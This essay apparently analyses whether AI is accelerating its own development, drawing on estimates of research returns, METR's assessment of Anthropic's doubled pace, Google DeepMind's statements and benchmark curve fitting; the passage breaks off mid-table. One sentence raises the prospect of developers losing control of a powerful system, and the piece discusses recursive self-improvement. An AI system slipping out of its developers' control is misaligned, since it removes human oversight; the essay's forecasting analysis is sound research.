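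Suppose 40% of the apples are within the robot's reach. The share of apples left on the tree is then

0.4 × e^(−ax − by) + 0.6 × e^(−ax)

where x is the money spent on people, y is the money spent on robots, and a and b measure how quickly each finds apples. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high apples, which only people can pick. The table shows the apples left if a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, so that a robot searches five times as fast for the same money.

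| Total budget | Robots only | People only | Robots first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 90% | 84% |
| 2 | 75% | 82% | 75% |
| 5 | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| 10 | 60% | 37% | 34% |
| 20 | 60% | 14% | 12% |

The robots start faster, but people overtake them at a budget of about 4.4. The best plan is to spend the first 2 units on robots and everything after that on people. The robots will have picked a quarter of the apples by the time people take over, and people then pick the rest at the same proportional rate as they would have without robots. So in this model each generation of AI brings a one-time jump in progress, whereas models in which AI makes researchers more productive, or replaces them, imply a lasting speed-up.

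The budget at which people begin to outperform AI agents is a measure of how good the agents are. In April 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents could improve well-studied software as much as a professional could in about a week, though they also gave a figure of around a month. Running the agent a second time would not add another week's worth of improvement, because it has already found most of the improvements it can make.

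Their main evidence comes from projects to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on one such project for about two days. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time to match GPT-2 by around 11%. Karpathy considered the improvements real but not ground-breaking. In a public contest of the same kind, competitors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. One human idea, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and companies have since used it to train much larger models. Two of the AI contributions cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%.

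This evidence is from early 2026, and AI systems have improved since then. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had been solving the easiest unsolved problems in mathematics and might solve a few more after the next big advance. AI systems have since proved some of the most famous open conjectures in the field. That fits the model, in which taller robots reach new apples, but it also suggests that AI's abilities can improve quickly.

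Cunningham and Shetty also consider a robot that grows one centimetre taller for every ten apples it picks and eats. If each extra centimetre brings 12 new apples within reach, the robot grows by another 1.2 centimetres, and each round of growth is larger than the last. If each centimetre brings only eight, the rounds shrink, and an initial centimetre leads to no more than five centimetres of growth in total. Whether AI progress could sustain itself therefore depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of current systems. The number of apples could also vary with height, so the robot might grow quickly through a dense part of the tree and then stop at a bare patch.

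The model leaves out several things that would make progress smoother or faster. AI helps human researchers work faster, and their new discoveries create easy improvements for agents to find. Companies also release models so often that many small jumps could look like steady acceleration.

### Acceleration in skills that are easy to check

An agent can improve a program quickly if it can tell within minutes whether a change has helped. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to contribute more to making models cheaper to run or finding better ways to prompt them than to designing new architectures (the basic structures of models). A new architecture may need a long and expensive training run before anyone knows if it is better.

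Growth could come in spurts, which end when the parts AI cannot improve account for most of the cost. Some gains also have a natural limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency. But some algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may have much further to go, so one spurt could follow another.

The software loop could also accelerate while most of AI's other abilities lag, because computers can check the answers to many problems in AI research. Chan and colleagues expect that progress in biology may depend more on real experiments, which are slower, more expensive and harder to interpret.

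If software starts to improve twice as fast, but each 1% improvement now adds only half as much to AI's abilities outside research, those abilities grow no faster than before. Chan and colleagues note that society would have more time to respond if AI became superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it surpassed humans in general.

A narrow acceleration might broaden, however. An AI system optimized only for benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that such a discovery could quickly spread the gains to other kinds of work. Current data shortages are therefore weak evidence that broader abilities would continue to lag.

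### Rapid progress with gradual effects

Even rapid progress in AI may change the rest of the world slowly. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on what AI can do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

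Narayanan and Kapoor made part of this case in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that where mistakes can be dangerous, organizations adopt AI decades after its invention. Many still use simple statistical models, partly because nobody can foresee everything a more complex model might do. For example, the company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

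These are reasons to expect AI to change medicine or the economy gradually, but they are weak evidence about how fast AI itself will improve. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for hospitals or regulators. Years of AI progress could therefore happen in months, while most organizations had barely begun to use the results. A few people could also misuse a powerful system, or its developers could lose control of it, before it was in wide use.

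Slow adoption of new models could still hold back AI progress, because AI companies would earn less and could buy fewer chips. This matters most if progress depends on having more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also point to political resistance. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A software loop that could run on existing chips would be much less affected by either problem.

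## How large the returns to AI research have been

People who expect progress to accelerate and those who expect it to stay steady or slow disagree first about whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. AI does not yet do all the research, so researchers estimate r from past research done by people.

### Two growth rates

When software grows at a steady rate, the two opposing effects in the Jones equation, more research effort and harder ideas, cancel out. The growth rate of effort times λ then equals the growth rate of software times β, which gives

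r = λ/β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

If software doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years, r is 2. Nobody has to know λ or β separately.

The formula is exact only while growth is steady. The ratio is lower than the true r if software progress is speeding up because companies have recently expanded their research faster than before, and higher if progress is slowing down. This affects recent data because some research inputs have not grown steadily. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

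### Computer chips

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that each doubling had come to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This fall in research productivity doesn't show on a logarithmic graph of transistor counts, which is nearly a straight line.

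According to the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues (2017) got this number by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the average income of men with a university degree. The result is the number of researchers that the money could have hired. It grew by 6.8% a year from 1971 to 2014, while chip density grew by about 35% a year.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate of chip density divided by the number of researchers. The growth rate barely changed while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so productivity fell to about an eighteenth of what it had been. Density kept growing steadily because the industry hired fast enough to make up for the loss. The Jones equation implies that if companies had kept their research staff at its 1971 size, density would have doubled about ten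 times by 2014 instead of 21, and the last doubling would have taken more than seven years.

Dividing 35% by 6.8% gives an r of about 5. Research effort doubled about four times while density doubled 21 times. Ideas got harder to find, but each doubling of density made the next only about 14% harder. Bloom and colleagues assume a λ of 1, in which case r falls below 1 only if each doubling makes the next more than twice as hard.

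In the American economy as a whole, by contrast, research effort has grown by 4.3% a year since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Even if the economy's overall productivity had grown by 2% a year, r would be less than a half. So evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, which critics of the intelligence explosion often cite, does not by itself mean that r is below 1.

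An r of 5 did not make chip progress explode. Better chips helped engineers design the next ones but did not replace the engineers, and the research staff grew mainly because companies hired more people.

The estimate also depends on whose research counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions, and each implies a different r.

| Research included | Growth in effort, 1971–2014 | r |
|---|---|---|
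| Only the part that patents link to chips | 8 times | 7.2 |
| Main estimate | 18 times | 5.2 |
| Broad count, with less weight on conglomerates | 26 times | 4.6 |
| Intel alone, chip-related part | 347 times | 2.5 |

Intel's research budget in 1971 was 0.4% of the industry total. Its research effort grew 347-fold because the company started from almost nothing, but it used ideas from the whole industry, so the growth of its own effort is a poor measure of the research behind its progress. Estimates of r based on young AI companies have the same weakness.

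### Spending and labour

These figures count spending on equipment and materials, as well as salaries, as research effort. An r of 5 therefore applies when a research industry expands all of these together. In a software loop on fixed chips, only the number and quality of AI researchers would grow, and Chan and colleagues point out that the r for labour alone is lower.

How far the r for labour falls below the r for spending depends on how much labour contributes to research. Suppose 1% more researchers with the same equipment raise total research effort by only 0.5%. The r for labour is then half the r for spending, or about 2.6 for chips. Economists often estimate labour's contribution from its share of the budget, assuming that companies spend each dollar where it helps most. AI companies spend much more of their research money on computing power than on people, so the reduction is larger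 for them.

### Early estimates for software

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho applied the Jones equation to several kinds of software, including Stockfish, a free, volunteer-developed chess program. They measured its progress by how much less computing power a new version needs to play as well as an old one. Progress from 2013 to 2024 was mostly gradual, with a jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted neural networks.

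Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in their article for Forethought, list the central estimates for five fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

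For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range for r was 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems had improved by 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates had grown by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. They advise treating this estimate with especially great caution because most programmers do not invent algorithms.

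Chess has a similar problem, because a measure of research effort could count only the few people who work on the best chess programs, or everyone in the world who researches game-playing software. If chess software improves by 50% a year and the small group also grows by 50% a year, r is 1. If we count the large group instead, and it grows by 10% a year, r is more than 4. Erdil and colleagues note that small groups often grow much faster in a new field because they start from a low base.

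Comparing how well different measures of effort predict progress often doesn't show which one to use. Erdil and colleagues think any serious measure should at least predict progress better than a model in which research effort has no effect, but often none of the available measures does. Research could still be driving progress in these cases, because when effort and software both grow smoothly, a simple trend line fits about as well as a model of research, and the record contains very little information about r.

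### Three fields of AI research

In 2025, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill made new estimates of the returns to research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which progress would slow down.

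Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of authors. For software progress, they had only one average growth rate per field rather than yearly figures, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume progress was steady.

We can learn something about the ratio of λ to β from a single trend, but very little about either value alone. Taken literally, the average λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use means that doubling the number of human researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because some of them will duplicate one another's work. Smarter AI could justify a λ above 1 in a model of automated research, but these estimates come from counting human researchers' papers.

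This weakens Chan and colleagues' forecast that progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months, because the forecast depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 0.7 and r stayed at 1.39, β would be about 0.5 and the tenfold speedup would take about 32 months.

### Computing power as a research input

Counting papers leaves out computing power, so Ho and Whitfill did a second calculation using OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, computing power about 3.7-fold, and the efficiency of training language models about threefold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1.

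To combine staff and computing power into one measure of effort, they weighted each by its share of the research budget. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024, which puts the share of computing at 59%. Including pay in shares and a wider range of research costs, and leaving out staff who don't do research, raises it to about 75%. They took the middle, 67%. This gives

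growth rate of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The r of 0.96 applies to a company whose staff and computing power are both growing. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling the number of AI researchers would multiply research effort by only 2^0.33, an increase of 26%. The r for labour is therefore about a third of 0.96, or 0.32. The same correction lowers the estimates based on paper counts from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Even the top of the interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07.

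The correction assumes that people and computing power can replace each other to a moderate degree, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, and that chips do not become more useful for research as software improves. If software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many equally useful experiments, the computing power available for research effectively doubles too, and the correction disappears. Researchers dispute whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. Depending on the answer, the same historical record gives an r of either 1.39, as Chan and colleagues found, or about 0.46.

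Cunningham and colleagues did a similar calculation in 2026. They assumed that both software quality and research effort triple every year, which gives an r of 1 for all research inputs together. They also collected other estimates of software progress, and the table shows the r each one implies if effort still triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly improvement in software | r for all inputs |
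|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of frontier-sized models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, Cunningham and colleagues' choice | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All of AI development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All of AI development, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

If people contribute a third of research effort, the r for labour is below 1 in every row. If better software increases the supply of experiments enough that this correction is unnecessary, r is exactly at the threshold of 1 in the third row and above it in the last two.

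### Errors in both directions

Counting papers or staff leaves out people who contribute from elsewhere. For example, language models use "residual connections" (shortcuts between a network's layers), which came largely from computer vision research. Leaving these people out does not bias the estimate if their numbers grow as fast as the numbers of people counted. But universities have probably added staff and computing power more slowly than AI companies, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r. For other neighbouring fields, the direction of the error is unknown.

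Most estimates also omit improvements that developers make after pretraining, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often helped on particular tasks more than a fivefold increase in training computing power would, and occasionally as much as about a hundredfold increase. They suggest that including such gains could as much as double r, and that including new abilities might double it again. These factors are guesses, and a fair count would also have to include the growing number of people who work on such improvements, which would lower r.

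A different problem is that the estimates measure how much compute it takes to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can support depends on how much compute it takes to run one. Chan and colleagues report that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware explains part of that fall. If software has improved the efficiency of running models faster than that of training them, for the same research effort, then r for running models is higher than the published estimates, though nobody has measured it.

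Training efficiency matters if developers use it to make AI researchers smarter. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency makes each AI researcher worth twice as many ordinary researchers, but they call this assumption questionable. If the number more than doubles, the estimates of r are too low.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The growth of computing power probably pushes the estimates the other way. Researchers cannot observe software quality directly, so they usually estimate how much of AI's improvement comes from more computing power and attribute the rest to software. This method is sound only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing power for small models as for large ones.

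*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tests this assumption by training old and new kinds of language model at a range of sizes. The largest difference they found was between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design it replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to predict text moderately well, and 29 times as much to predict it better. They estimate a gap of about 77-fold at the amounts of computing power in use in 2017, when the transformer appeared.

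Some improvements don't depend on scale. The choice between SGD and Adam, two procedures for adjusting a model during training, made about the same proportional difference at every size, as did the changes between early and modern transformers.

The value of the transformer thus rose from 7.9 to 29 without any new idea, because developers used more computing power. Measuring progress only on small models would give three doublings of software quality, while measuring it on larger models would give almost five for the same research effort. If all past progress had followed this pattern, an r of 1.4 estimated while computing power was growing would fall to about 0.9 with computing power fixed. The real reduction should be smaller, since some improvements work equally well at every model size.

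This reduction is separate from the threefold one for experiments, and both could apply at once. A shortage of experimental compute limits how many ideas researchers can test, while a limit on training runs reduces the value of some successful ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues consider Gundlach and colleagues' evidence conclusive against the usual formula, in which AI capability is A × T, software quality times training computing power. They contrast it with an extreme alternative:

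capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, as in the usual formula. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 does not increase capability further, because the computers are too small to benefit from the better algorithms. If T doubles to 20, capability can rise to 400. In this case, an automated laboratory could keep finding much better algorithms without improving capability until it got more chips.

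Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large models because they expected more computing power every year. They had little reason to look for methods that only help on small budgets, although university researchers do some of this work. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have every reason to look for them. The historical record depends partly on which ideas people looked for, so it could understate how much progress is possible on fixed chips.

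### Experiments that would narrow the range

More years of the same data would not distinguish between these explanations, because staff, computing power and software have all grown together. Experiments can change one of them at a time.

A developer could repeat Gundlach and colleagues' tests with more recent methods, training models of several sizes with the methods of 2023 and again with those of 2026. If the newer methods are ten times as efficient at every size, the growth of computing power has not inflated the estimates much. If they are ten times as efficient for the largest models but only three times for small ones, small training runs would have gained less than half of the measured doublings in efficiency.

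Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. To find out, researchers could train an old and a new algorithm on the same data, then train one algorithm on old data and again on new data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that better data accounts for most of what is called algorithmic progress. If so, the returns would depend on how well AI can produce better training data for itself, and paper counts do not measure that ability.

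The most useful number may be computing power's contribution to research, which Ho and Whitfill assumed to be 67%. The randomised trials that Cunningham and colleagues propose would measure it directly. With an r of 1.39 for all inputs, the r for labour stays above 1 only if that contribution is below 28%. In that case, doubling a team's computing power without adding staff should speed up its progress by less than about 21%, compared with 59% under Ho and Whitfill's assumption. A trial would not have to be very precise to distinguish these two cases.

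Companies could also publish figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research, and little on the computing power behind models since 2024. They want separate figures for researchers and other staff, and a price index for research, since computing gets cheaper every year while salaries do not. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider making companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research.

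Some of the experiments would be hard to do outside a few companies, because testing whether a method still works at the frontier takes enough computing power for a frontier training run. Even a precise estimate of r for today's laboratories would describe research teams that grow two- or threefold a year. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers much faster, and no existing data show whether the Jones equation would hold then.

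## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI could do much of a company's research work without speeding up its progress, if that work wasn't what limited progress. Progress could also double in speed and then stay at that pace. It can keep accelerating by itself only if each improvement brings the next one sooner, even with no growth in staff or chips. By late 2026 there was strong evidence that AI was doing much of the work and fairly good evidence that progress at one company had sped up, but much weaker evidence that progress could keep accelerating by itself.

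### More code and busier agents

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per person per day to the company's software as in 2021 to 2024. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes more than 80% of that code, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* (2026). By mid-August, coding agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday. Li and colleagues caution that such figures measure how much people use AI, not how much research effort it adds.

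Producing eight times as much code increases research output by less than eight times. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) estimates the increase for researchers who used to spend half their time coding. If coding and their other work matter equally, and they now produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The answer hardly changes if code is a poor substitute for other work. Researchers would then have moved time away from coding, so to produce eight times as much code they must have become even faster at it, which freed more time for other work.

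Progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance does not increase. Kwa uses a rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55. Under this rule, a 2.8-fold rise in researchers' output makes progress 1.77 times as fast. If people contribute only a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, progress would be 1.4 times as fast.

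Even these figures assume that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.83 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, and AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the 2.8 falls to about 2. People also write programs they would not have bothered with before, such as a web page for viewing their AI agents' runs, and these add little to research. But Kwa's calculation leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. His central estimate is that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

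### Why self-reported gains run high

People who estimate their own gains from AI usually give higher numbers, partly because they misjudge how long the work would have taken without it. In a 2025 METR trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, and the experimenters randomly chose which ones allowed AI. The programmers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

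Another reason is that saving time on a task is worth less than it seems if the task was hardly worth doing. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast, but that the value of their work had risen only 1.4- to 2-fold. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but might not have built it at all without AI.

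Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a true fourfold gain very unlikely and suggests that an outside party run such surveys. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of only about 1.6.

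By October, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated their gain at about 12-fold in informal Slack polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. By Greenblatt's rule, a true 12-fold gain in labour would make progress almost four times as fast, but Anthropic's benchmark scores suggest about half that.

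### Twice the pace at Anthropic

Those scores come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most detailed outside study of the question so far. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 key employees. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

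Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had previously published because it includes newer models that the company has not released. The difference shows how much outsiders can miss if they see only public models.

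METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. If so, other improvements must have sped up by more than overall progress did. Suppose better software and more computing power had each contributed half of Anthropic's earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume for AI in general. If computing power kept growing at its old pace, software would have to improve 2.8 times as fast as before to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast.

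METR attributes roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and makes few fully autonomous contributions. METR saw no sign that a shortage of chips, data or ideas would stop progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

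Infobae reports that the estimate could be too high, because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

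METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and judged that it understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. The policy counts expected speed-ups as well as observed ones. Anthropic based its statement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones, so the statement is better evidence of Anthropic's expectations than of what AI had already done.

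A doubling is far less than what Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress are compressed into months. It also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Companies have been giving AI researchers a rapidly growing share of their chips, and more research effort speeds up progress even if r is well below 1. To learn whether r is above 1, METR would need to know how much research effort had grown as well as how much faster the models had improved.

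### Google DeepMind's two accounts

By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

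A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the *Financial Times* a different explanation, attributing the company's faster releases and better models to advances in recursive self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He gave no details of how it worked, Xataka notes, and also credited bets the company had made six or seven months earlier. He insisted there had been no great sudden change.

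The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because AI can contribute to every new model without changing the overall trend if its contribution grows gradually or only offsets the rising difficulty of research. The October report also predates Neon, another model Google released in November. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurements, and he made his claim while investors were worried about Alphabet's plan to spend 205 billion dollars this year, mostly on AI. The October report did give measurements, so it is the better evidence until Google publishes newer figures.

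Anthropic and Google DeepMind could both be right about their own progress. They have different models, staff and chips, and each measures progress with its own index. A speed-up at one company is therefore weak evidence of a speed-up across the industry.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate directly whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They applied their condition on the strength of feedback loops, measuring capability with the ECI. In past data, making software twice as good adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI. They also assume an r of 1, which means those 4.5 points have to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point, to keep progress from slowing.

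In their notation, the loop sustains itself if

r × (proportional rise in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when software improves by a factor of e (about 2.7). If r is 1, the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

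To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume that AI did not yet speed up engineering at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, and Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold gain from AI. Spread evenly over the 16 points, this gives

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9% per point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, research effort would have had to rise almost 12-fold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably did not sustain itself over this period, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

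The 9% is a high estimate of the average because it relies on a self-reported gain that is probably exaggerated and treats engineers' productivity as total research effort. If people contribute a third of that effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity gives only about 3% per point. The calculation also uses figures from different models, since staff reported the fourfold gain for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run to Opus 4.8.

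But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, each of those points would have raised productivity by 19%. Anthropic's Slack polls suggest such an increase. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff reported a 12-fold gain in October, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If their research effort had really doubled while the models gained fewer than 4.5 points, the loop would have passed the threshold. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, so they cannot establish that this happened, but they are a reason to measure recent models separately.

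The threshold depends on r, so it is as uncertain as the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of software progress that imply values of r from about 0.4 to 2.1.

| Value of r | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 40% |
| 1 | about 15% |
| 2.1 | about 7% |

With an r of 2.1, even an average of 9% would be enough. The figure of 6.5 is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues got it from the effect of adding computing power, assuming that better software has the same effect. If some software improvements help only when training runs get larger, better software would add fewer points on a fixed set of chips, and the threshold would be higher.

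Their paper also suggests a way to estimate the gain without self-reports. Older studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer imply that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this figure by the share of the research budget that goes to running AI gives the effect on total research effort. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI if the figure is 30%, and all of it if the figure is 15%. No company has published that share. OpenAI has reported how fast coding agents' share of its research computing power grew, but not where it started.

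### Exponential or faster

Public benchmarks could show whether progress is accelerating even if r is unknown. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, originally doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that for models released in 2024 and 2025 it doubled about every three and a half months, a roughly tenfold increase each year.

A halving of the doubling time could be a single switch from a slower exponential to a faster one, or part of a continuing rise in the growth rate. *METR Time Horizons* includes a third possibility, in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026. METR considers its current measurements unreliable above about 16 hours, so they do little to distinguish these possibilities for the best new models.

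Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and a test called WeirdML. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Fitting all the data at once would favour flexible curves, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, tested how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

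Three of the four measures had accelerated since 2023 instead of following a single straight line. A pair of straight lines fit them best, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the older ones. On a logarithmic scale, such as that of METR's time horizon, a straight line represents exponential growth, so this pattern is one exponential followed by a faster one.

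Several other accelerating curves fit each measure almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely. Progress on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, had not accelerated. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train models on the results, so the acceleration may cover fewer skills than it appears to. It also began with a new way of training models in 2024, and its timing gives little reason to think that AI doing AI research caused it.

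The growth rate of a total can rise even when none of its parts is growing faster than before. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Throughout this period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. If both companies kept growing at the same rates, their combined revenue would never grow faster than Anthropic's. The same thing can happen to a measure of AI that adds together skills improving at different rates.

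### How early an observer could tell

Li and colleagues calculate how soon even an ideal observer could distinguish exponential growth from self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, improvements arrive at random times and each raises software quality by the same percentage. The average rate of arrival stays constant under exponential growth but rises with each improvement under acceleration. The observer sees every improvement and knows both the starting rate and exactly how much acceleration to look for.

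The number of improvements that the observer has to see is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ measures how much each improvement raises the arrival rate (it is the increase in the rate's logarithm), and z depends on the risk of error that the observer accepts. For a 5% risk of either mistake, z is 1.645. The table applies the formula to Chan and colleagues' estimates, in which software first doubles about every 4.5 months and the growth rate rises as A^0.39.

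| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Rise in A by then | Growth rate, compared with the start | Average time taken | Average time to infinity |
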